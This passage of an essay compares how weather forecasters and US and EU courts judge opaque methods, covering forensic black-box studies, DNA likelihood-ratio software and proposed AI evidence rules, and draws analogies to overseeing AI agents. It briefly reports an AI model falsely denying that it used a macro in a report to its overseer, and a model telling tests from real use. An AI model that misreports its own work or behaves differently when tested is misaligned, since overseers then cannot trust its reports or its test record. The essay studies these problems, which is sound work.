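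Some faults are harder to fix that way. About three days into a forecast, AICON starts to produce unrealistically heavy rain at the same few points along coastlines. ECMWF fixed a similar problem by giving soil moisture less weight in training, but AICON's German developers are still investigating theirs. Developers can correct a model by trial and error without knowing what caused the fault, though it may take a while.

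Hakim and Masanam (2023), in *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*, tested whether Pangu-Weather, a learned model trained on data from 1979 to 2017, behaves like the atmosphere in situations it was not trained on. They held an average atmosphere steady by subtracting the change the model would have made to it at each step. Then they added a local disturbance and watched it develop. They expected the effects to appear all over the world at once, since nothing in the training prevented this.

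The effects spread at realistic speeds. In one experiment, researchers lowered the pressure at a single height and left the air at rest. Wind began to blow towards the low. It reached about 10 metres per second after three hours, and after six it blew roughly along the lines of equal pressure, as expected on a rotating Earth. In another experiment, they placed areas of low pressure in the tropical Atlantic. Weak ones faded and stronger ones grew into hurricanes, but a strong one with all the moisture removed died away.

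Overseers can run similar counterfactual tests on a language model, but physicists already know how the weather should respond, so they don't have to guess which change matters or what a good response looks like. The agreement was qualitative, and Hakim and Masanam didn't run the same experiments on a physics-based model. Even so, a model that had only memorised typical weather maps would probably have failed these tests.

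Researchers have begun to look inside these models too. McTaggart-Cowan and colleagues cite work by MacMillan and Ouellette and by Cheon that found internal features for specific weather patterns. They note that some regulators are starting to require explanations. Hogsett also wants to know why a model gave its answer. But the services put their learned models into operation without waiting for this research.

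### Weather that has never happened before

A track record covers only conditions that have already occurred, and a model trained on past weather might fail in a record-breaking heatwave. Zhang and colleagues reported in 2026 that learned models underestimated record-breaking extremes, especially heat, and that a physics-based model did better.

Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* that this comparison was unfair. The learned models had been trained to minimise squared error, so each forecast was an average of possible outcomes, like the 5 millimetres in each cell, while the physics-based forecast was one possible outcome. An average will rarely break a record, even when a record is quite likely.

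In a comparison of ensemble forecasts for temperatures over land in 2022, 39 to 45 percent of the heat records that occurred were hotter than every forecast in ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, compared with 9 to 17 percent and 11 to 21 percent for two learned ensembles from Google. Records also occurred about one and a half times as often as the physics-based ensemble predicted. The better of the two learned ensembles predicted their frequency almost exactly on average.

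A simple statistical correction helped the physics-based ensemble a lot. After the correction, only 9 to 16 percent of records exceeded every forecast, but the ensemble predicted too many records and still scored worse overall than the learned ensembles. The comparison covers a single year, and ECMWF has since upgraded its physics-based model, reducing large temperature errors, so the gap may now be smaller.

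Other studies reached similar results. *Beyond the record* (2026) found that learned ensembles outperformed physics-based models for most variables, even when conditions exceeded local records. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) adjusted for the difference between averages and single outcomes, and found that learned models gave more informative forecasts of extremes in most settings. Cyclone intensity remains an exception in the operational models.

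A local record is a fairly mild novelty, however. A temperature unheard of in London may be ordinary in Madrid, and the physics is the same in both places. These results are good evidence that learned models can apply what they have learned in one place to another, but weaker evidence of how they would perform in a situation with no parallel anywhere in the training data.

### When a track record is enough

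Weather services can rely on track record because of several facts about the weather, and most of them don't hold for AI agents.

Weather forecasts can be checked against outcomes frequently. A model that runs four times a day makes 1,460 global forecasts a year. Neighbouring places and successive days tend to have similar weather, so the number of independent tests is much smaller than the number of places and times forecast, but there are still enough to reveal most common faults within a season. AI agents may provide even more tests, since some complete millions of tasks.

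The outcomes are also public. Many organisations own thermometers and rain gauges, and anyone can compare a forecast with the readings. The German service publishes AICON's forecasts openly, so a rival or a university can find faults that the service missed or prefers not to disclose. By contrast, the companies that make or use AI agents hold most of the agents' records.

Forecasts don't change the weather, even when people act on them. In the pneumonia model's data, by contrast, treatment had changed who died. A bank's decisions also affect the outcomes it can observe, since it never finds out whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. An AI agent is designed to change the world, and it may also write the report its overseer uses to judge the result, as Claude Mythos Preview did when it falsely denied using a macro.

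Even weather services have to protect this independence. Many check forecasts against their own estimate of what the weather was, which comes partly from their own model and so shares its errors. For this reason, the intercomparison uses estimates from five different centres.

Finally, a weather model doesn't behave strategically. It receives the same kind of input in tests as in daily use, and its training wouldn't reward it for treating them differently. A model can still exploit a score without any strategy, as it does when it blurs its forecasts, but the blurring appears in both tests and daily use, so people who look at the maps can catch it. A clean test record offers less assurance about a model like Claude Opus 4.6, which can often tell a simulated conversation from a real one.

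## How courts judge forensic methods they cannot fully inspect

A court that convicts someone because of a fingerprint may never learn whether that person left it. The court also can't fully inspect the method. An examiner can point to the ridges that persuaded her, but calling two prints a match is a trained judgement, and she can't explain every step of it. For decades, American courts accepted such testimony because examiners were experienced and gave confident reasons, although almost nobody measured how often they were wrong.

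### What the judge has to decide

In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the US Supreme Court made federal judges responsible for checking that scientific testimony is reliable before a jury hears it. The Court suggested five factors: whether the method can be and has been tested, its error rate, whether other scientists have reviewed it, whether standards govern its use, and whether the relevant scientific community generally accepts it. None of the five requires a full account of how the method reaches its answers.

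According to the National Academies' *Reference Guide on Forensic Feature Comparison Evidence* (2025), Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires that the expert be qualified, that the opinion help the jury and rest on sufficient facts, and that the method be reliable both in general and as the expert applied it. A fingerprint examiner whose method works well on clear prints could still fail the last requirement if the print in the case is more smudged than any the studies covered. Forecasters face the same problem when they choose between a model's record on all storms and its record on storms like the one they are forecasting.

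A 2023 amendment to the rule made explicit that whoever offers the testimony must show that it more likely than not meets these requirements. The committee behind the amendment also told forensic experts who use subjective methods not to claim complete certainty, and advised judges to get an estimate of the error rate where possible. A judge who has doubts can exclude the testimony or limit what the expert may tell the jury.

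### Reasons without error rates

In May 2004 the FBI arrested Brandon Mayfield, an American, because its examiners had matched his fingerprint to one associated with the train bombings in Madrid that March. He had no connection with the attacks, and the FBI later apologised. Around the same time, DNA tests were clearing people whom juries had convicted partly on exaggerated forensic testimony.

These failures led to a review by the National Research Council. Its 2009 report, *Strengthening Forensic Science in the United States*, concluded that only DNA analysis had been rigorously shown to link evidence to a particular person or source consistently and with high certainty. For methods that relied on examiners' judgement, it found too few studies of accuracy and no error rates. It also pointed out that examiners had no feedback to alert them to mistakes.

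In 2016 the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) proposed that researchers test forensic examiners with black-box studies, since nobody could inspect an examiner's judgement. In these studies, researchers give examiners samples with known answers and count the mistakes, without asking how the examiners reached their conclusions. PCAST wanted experts to claim no more accuracy than such studies had shown, and to report the highest plausible error rate so that jurors would know how inaccurate the method might be. Of the non-DNA methods it reviewed, it found only fingerprint comparison valid, with several caveats.

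The National District Attorneys Association objected that methods based on experience are not all "scientific" and do not all need validation studies. PCAST replied that none of its critics had identified another way to establish that a subjective method works. A check by a second examiner is useful, but two examiners with the same training may make the same mistake.

The Department of Justice published a longer reply in January 2021. It argued that PCAST was wrong to apply the standards of measurement science, because examiners compare patterns by eye and do not measure them. It also rejected PCAST's six requirements for a valid study, which included representative samples and independent oversight. The Department said that each requirement was uncontroversial but that no authority required a study to meet all six.

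The department's third and best objection is that an error rate from a study may not apply to a particular examiner in a particular case, because examiners differ in skill and some prints are much harder than others. Studies also usually leave out the second examiner who would check a match in a real laboratory. In a Miami fingerprint study, researchers sent 17 false matches to other examiners for checking, and none of the 15 responses confirmed the false match.

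This is a good reason to measure each laboratory's error rate with its usual checks in place, but a poor reason to do without error rates. If study results don't apply to casework, nobody knows the error rate in casework, and an examiner who testifies that a match is extremely strong evidence is relying only on her own confidence. The department had already stopped its own examiners from claiming certainty or an error rate of zero.

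### The FBI's fingerprint study

The Mayfield case led to the best-known black-box study. An FBI committee recommended such a study in 2006, and the bureau published it in 2011 with Noblis, a scientific nonprofit. According to the National Institute of Justice's *The History and Legacy of the Latent Fingerprint Black Box Study* (2022), 169 examiners volunteered. Each compared about 100 pairs of prints from a pool of 744, for a total of 17,121 decisions. Experts had deliberately included difficult pairs. Some prints had no match in an examiner's set, so examiners couldn't find the answers by elimination. The examiners didn't know the right answers, and the researchers didn't know which examiner had given which answer.

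In 4,083 comparisons of prints from different people, examiners declared six false matches. That is a false-positive rate of about 0.15 percent, which the study reported as 0.1 percent. PCAST wanted jurors to hear the top of the plausible range for this rate, which would be roughly 0.3 percent if the comparisons were independent. Examiners also wrongly excluded 7.5 percent of the pairs that came from the same person.

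The 0.1 percent is the share of pairs from different people that examiners wrongly match. People easily misread it, and the National Institute of Justice itself explains it as one wrong match in every 1,000 that examiners declare. A juror wants to know how many declared matches are wrong, which also depends on how many comparisons involve the wrong person.

Suppose examiners wrongly match 1 in 1,000 pairs from different people and correctly match 600 in 1,000 pairs from the same person. (The second figure is invented.) If a laboratory compares equal numbers of both kinds, only about one declared match in 600 will be wrong. But if it searches widely and makes 100 comparisons with the wrong person for every one with the right person, it will declare 100 false matches for every 600 correct ones, so one match in seven will be wrong. A search that picks out the most similar prints could make this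 worse, because the wrong people's prints will be unusually hard to tell from the right person's.

Courts began to use the study almost immediately. When a judge admitted fingerprint evidence against a man accused of bombing a federal courthouse in San Diego, he cited the study's six false matches. The study gave him a way to tell how often examiners report false matches, which no examiner's account of matching ridges could have provided.

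### What to do with "inconclusive"

Black-box studies of firearms examiners have been much more controversial. These examiners compare microscopic marks on bullets and cartridge cases to decide whether the same gun fired them. They can report an identification (the same gun), an elimination (different guns), or an inconclusive comparison. The reported error rate depends heavily on how researchers count the inconclusive answers.

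Imagine a study with 1,000 comparisons of cartridge cases from different guns. Examiners declare 10 false matches, correctly eliminate 500 pairs and call 490 inconclusive. The researchers could report any of three error rates:

| How inconclusive answers count | Calculation | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| As correct | 10 ÷ 1,000 | 1% |
| Left out | 10 ÷ 510 | 2% |
| As false matches | (10 + 490) ÷ 1,000 | 50% |

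Real studies show gaps just as large. Cuellar, Vanderplas and colleagues (2024), in *Methodological Problems in Every Black-Box Study of Forensic Firearm Comparisons*, recalculated the error rates in one large study of cartridge cases. The false-positive rate was 0.92 percent when they counted inconclusive answers as eliminations and 51.4 percent when they counted them as identifications. The false-negative rate ranged from 1.76 to 25.6 percent. They recommend reporting both extremes, as the US Food and Drug Administration advises for unclear results in medical tests.

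The 51.4 percent is an upper limit and almost certainly far above the true rate of false matches. An examiner who can't decide hasn't linked anyone's gun to a crime, and she is very unlikely to call every doubtful pair a match if forced to choose. But the low figure may be too low, because an examiner who knows she is being tested can avoid mistakes by answering "inconclusive" whenever a pair is hard.

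Undark's *Rifling Through the Evidence* describes a 2022 survey in which firearms examiners called about 20 percent of their real cases inconclusive. In studies, the share has exceeded 50 percent. If examiners in the imagined study worked as they do on real cases, they might leave only 200 of the 1,000 pairs undecided and answer 290 that they had left undecided in the test. If they wrongly matched a tenth of those 290, the 29 extra false matches would raise the false-match rate from 1 to 3.9 percent. The one-tenth is a guess, and a study that lets examiners skip the hard pairs can't measure how often they would wrongly match them.

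Cuellar and colleagues found serious faults in all 28 studies they reviewed. None had calculated in advance how many guns and examiners it needed, or shown that its guns, ammunition and examiners were typical of real cases. None reported using damaged or corroded guns. One of the largest was missing more than 30 percent of its data because examiners had dropped out or not answered.

Most studies also treated their comparisons as more independent than they were. Some guns leave marks that are much easier to tell apart than others do. In one study of 27 pistols of the same model, the share of correct eliminations ranged from 26 to 86 percent depending on the pistol. A thousand comparisons involving a few dozen guns therefore provide much less information than a thousand comparisons with a different gun each time, just as 300 runs of an AI model spread across 100 scenarios provide less information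 than 300 independent tests. One study reported a plausible range of 0.548 to 1.57 percent for its false-positive rate. When Cuellar and colleagues allowed for differences between guns, the range extended to at least 18 percent.

They conclude that nobody knows how often firearms examiners are wrong, not that examiners are often wrong. Alicia Carriquiry, a statistician quoted by Undark, says that high-resolution microscopy and suitable statistics give good results, and blames examiners' subjective evaluation of the marks.

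Some judges have responded by restricting what examiners may claim. In *United States v. Shipp* (2019), the court relied on a study suggesting that an examiner might declare a false match once in every 46 examinations. It let the examiner testify only that the marks on the bullet fragment and shell casing were "consistent with" the defendant's gun. This kept some useful evidence in the trial, though jurors may see little difference between "consistent with" and "a match".

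### Tests that examiners can recognise

Language models may behave differently when they recognise a test, and forensic examiners seem to as well. In 2015 Peter Stout, the head of the Houston Forensic Science Center, began slipping mock evidence with known answers into his laboratory's ordinary work. Examiners knew that any case might be a test. They won a gift card for correctly identifying one and owed Stout a dollar if they wrongly suspected a real case.

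Examiners sometimes saw through the disguise. One noticed that a gun smelled too old for the recent crime it was supposed to come from. In 2025 Nicholas Scurich, a psychologist at the University of California, Irvine, published an analysis of the results with Stout and others. They found that examiners who had spotted a test were 43.5 percent more likely to answer "inconclusive". Scurich considers this direct proof that examiners behave differently when they know someone is testing them. Itiel Dror, who studies bias in forensic science, went further and wrote that the data refute the validity of all black-box studies so far.

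Others dispute the analysis. Max Guyll, a psychologist who has run a firearms study, told Undark that several problems prevent firm conclusions. Todd Weller, a forensic scientist, said comparing one laboratory's quality checks with national studies was "comparing apples to oranges". The editor of the journal that published the paper said it had opened an investigation after people raised concerns.

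The result is plausible, but only three of the 11 examiners recognised the tests, for both bullets and cartridge cases, so the difference could partly reflect those three people's habits. Samples that look fake might also be harder to judge for some other reason. A laboratory could separate these explanations by choosing some test samples at random and telling the examiner beforehand that they were tests. Dror's conclusion seems too strong in any case. If examiners are more cautious in tests, the studies still show how they perform when cautious, which may be better than how they perform in ordinary work.

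Cuellar and colleagues also favour hiding test samples in real casework, because this would measure the error rate that courts need. It is hard to do well. Stout's staff, for example, have been trying to make bullets that look as if they had passed through a person and hit a wall.

### DNA software and its source code

Software could remove some of the examiner's judgement, but courts must then decide how much of the program the defence may see. A federal appeals court answered that question in March 2026 in the case of Hunter Anderson, whom federal prosecutors had charged with illegally possessing a gun. Pennsylvania police had seized the gun in a search, and it carried DNA from several people. The state police laboratory couldn't tell whether Anderson was one of them, so investigators turned to the company Cybergenetics and its program TrueAllele.

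TrueAllele calculates a likelihood ratio, which compares two explanations of the same mixture:

likelihood ratio = (probability of this mixture if Anderson contributed) ÷ (probability of this mixture if an unrelated person contributed instead)

The likelihood ratio was 11.5 trillion, which isn't the probability that the DNA was his. The odds that he contributed are that ratio multiplied by the odds based on all the other evidence. If the ratio is right, it is so large that the other evidence hardly matters.

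Anderson's lawyers wanted to examine TrueAllele's source code. In *United States of America v. Hunter Ryan Anderson*, Judge Bove (2026) held for the court that they did not need it under *Daubert*. The standard is whether the other side can test the program, and the defence could. It had a description of the algorithm and a log of code changes, and the government had offered it the use of a computer running TrueAllele, with the DNA profiles from the case and about 27,000 others. Cybergenetics had also analysed the same evidence with five other programs and got similar ratios.

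The government also pointed to 42 validation studies. In one from 2014, TrueAllele had a false-positive rate of 0.005 percent, while the government's expert put the rate for human analysts at 2 to 6 percent. The defence replied that programmers make an average of six errors per thousand lines of code. Bove dismissed this as speculation because nobody had connected the average to TrueAllele. One defence expert had reviewed TrueAllele's code in an earlier case, but at the hearing he identified no specific fault from that review.

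The government's expert estimated that the chance of a false match with a ratio as high as Anderson's was about one in 146 trillion. No study could have measured this, because by the 3/*n* rule it would take more than 400 trillion tests without a false match to support such a figure.

A number this small has to come from the program's own model of DNA. If the model's probabilities are correct, the average likelihood ratio among people who did not contribute is at most 1. So no more than one in 1,000 of them can get a ratio of 1,000 or higher, because otherwise those people alone would push the average above 1. In general,

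chance that a non-contributor gets a ratio of *k* or more ≤ 1/*k*

The tiny chance of a false match thus holds only if the model is right, the samples are correctly labelled and the software has no bugs. An error in any of these could be far more likely than one in a trillion, and would then account for nearly all the risk. The validation studies are evidence that such errors are rare, but they can only support a claim of one in thousands, not one in trillions.

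A New York case gives a reason to examine source code as well. The city's medical examiner's office had used its own program for DNA mixtures, the Forensic Statistical Tool, in many criminal cases. In 2016 Judge Valerie Caproni ordered the office to let the defence in *United States v. Johnson* examine the code. Nathaniel Adams, a software expert for the defence, found that the program sometimes left data out of its calculations with no warning to the user, but the office stood by the program.

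Testing could in principle have revealed this, but only if someone had tried the right mixtures and noticed that the ratios were slightly off. Reading the code showed what to look for, much as reading the pneumonia model revealed its dangerous rule about asthma. Bove's argument that the defence could test TrueAllele is sound, but it doesn't show that testing finds everything a code review would. Letting experts read the code under a confidentiality order, as a trial judge did in the earlier TrueAllele case, protects a company's secrets and places little burden on anyone.

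Another concern is whether the studies were independent. Only eight of the 42 had been peer-reviewed, and the government's expert had co-written seven of those eight. PCAST had asked for studies run by people with no stake in the outcome. In December 2024, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) completed a review of DNA mixture analysis, which found too little public data to assess programs like TrueAllele externally and independently. Bove answered that further outside review has never been decisive under *Daubert*, and that anonymous scientists had reviewed the eight papers.

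This may be correct as law, since a judge only has to decide whether a method is reliable enough for a jury to hear. Bove left the remaining doubts for cross-examination. But Anderson never went to trial, because he pleaded guilty after the judge admitted the evidence. He kept his right to appeal and was sentenced to 78 months in prison. When most of the pressure on a defendant comes from one number, a lenient admissibility test may be the only check on that number. Weather services publish their forecasts for rivals to check, and NIST essentially complains that DNA software has no equivalent.

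### A rule for evidence from AI

Rule 702 clearly applied to TrueAllele's results because an expert presented them and could defend them. It's unclear whether the rule applies when nobody testifies as an expert, such as when a police technician uploads a photograph to a facial recognition system and shows the jury the result without knowing how the system works.

To close this gap, the federal judiciary's committee on evidence rules published a proposed Rule 707 in August 2025, which would hold machine-generated evidence offered without an expert to the same standards as an expert's testimony. Judge Furman (2026) describes the mixed response in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association thought the problem was already urgent, while others wanted to wait. Many objected that the term "machine-generated" was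 too broad. Commenters also disagreed about whether an expert should always have to explain the system or whether good results in unbiased tests could be enough.

The committee's revised draft covers only AI. It would ordinarily require the party offering the evidence to have an expert explain how the system reliably produced it, but in exceptional circumstances a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests. According to a note to the draft, if nobody can explain a system's results, judges should usually find that it has not been shown to be reliable. The party could still overcome this if an expert described how the system was trained and studies showed a low error rate.

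So under the draft, a party normally has to provide an explanation, and has to justify relying on a track record instead. Law360's *Judiciary Advisers Back Development Of AI Evidence Rules* quotes Judge Sullivan, a committee member, on why this alternative should be allowed. He said that technology was reaching a point where no witness could explain how the machine learns, which "doesn't mean it's not reliable".

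The draft has not become a rule. On 7 May 2026 the committee decided not to publish it for another round of comments, and reported this to its parent committee for that body's June meeting. Overley (2026), in *Judiciary Panel Punts AI Rules, Mulls Judges' Survey Results*, called this a dramatic delay. The committee wanted to hear from technical experts first. LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* describes a symposium scheduled for October, which was to consider whether the rule was needed at all and to discuss a separate draft rule on deepfakes. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the project, amid concerns about the burden on lawyers and about how to define AI.

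Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, would solve the problem by treating AI more like a person. Witnesses generally can't tell a jury what another person told them, because that is hearsay, but Bellin points out that no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the culprit. He would extend the definition of hearsay to statements by AI and use the existing framework to decide which ones to admit (article summary reproduced in Solum, 2026, *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*).

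The committee thought the hearsay rule was a poor fit because its purpose is to make people available for cross-examination, and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. One can question a chatbot, but its answers may be no better as evidence than the shoppers' explanations of why they chose the last pair of stockings. Changing the input and running the system again would be a better equivalent of cross-examination, and is roughly what the government offered Anderson's lawyers. Bellin's approach would at least keep out the officer's report of what ChatGPT concluded, unless the prosecution could justify it. But to do that, the prosecution would still need to show that the system was reliable, and the hearsay rule provides no way to measure its error rate.

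### Instruments and decisions

Courts ask more of people who make decisions than of the instruments they rely on. A breathalyser or a DNA program only has to be reliable enough for its purpose. A judge has to give reasons, and a higher court can reverse her if they are bad. A losing party would be right to object if she gave none and produced a certificate showing that 95 percent of her rulings were correct. (American juries are an important exception, because they usually convict or acquit without giving reasons.)

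This difference has at least two justifications. Researchers can make a DNA mixture in a laboratory and know who contributed to it, but nobody has a set of known correct answers for whether a criminal sentence is fair or whether a bank should risk lending to a borrower. High average accuracy also doesn't help someone whose own case was decided wrongly. She needs to know what counted against her before she can point out that it was false or irrelevant.

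European law gives people a right to information about automated decisions. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing about 10 euros a month after an automated credit assessment. The EU's Court of Justice ruled that she was entitled to an explanation, in a form she could understand, of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complicated formula or an algorithm would not be enough. If the credit agency considered some of the information a trade secret, it had to give that information to a regulator or court, which would weigh her rights against the agency's.

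Anderson's lawyers, by contrast, received the algorithm, and the American court counted that disclosure in the government's favour. The two rulings are compatible because the explanations had different purposes. An expert can use an algorithm to plan tests of a program, but a customer who has been refused can't use it to dispute the decision.

In the European ruling, the court suggested that it could be enough to tell the customer how different data about her would have changed the result. She could use this counterfactual test, done on her behalf, to check whether the agency had the wrong address or someone else's debts. The ruling doesn't require the explanation to mention what the system believed or wanted. But the explanation has to describe the principles *actually* applied, so a plausible story that a language model wrote afterwards would not satisfy the duty unless someone had checked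 it against what the system did.

An accurate counterfactual would not settle every complaint either. If the customer learns that she would have got the contract had she lived longer at her address, and that her record is correct, she may still think it unfair to judge her by how often she has moved. The people who chose to use the system have to defend that choice themselves, because they cannot answer her objection by citing the system's error rate or its activations.

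The line between an instrument and a decision is not always clear. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the same European court held that a credit score can count as an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily. By that reasoning, a company can't avoid the duty to explain by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends. American evidence law has no similar principle for likelihood ratios, even though few prosecutors, jurors or defendants would feel free to disregard a ratio of 11.5 trillion.
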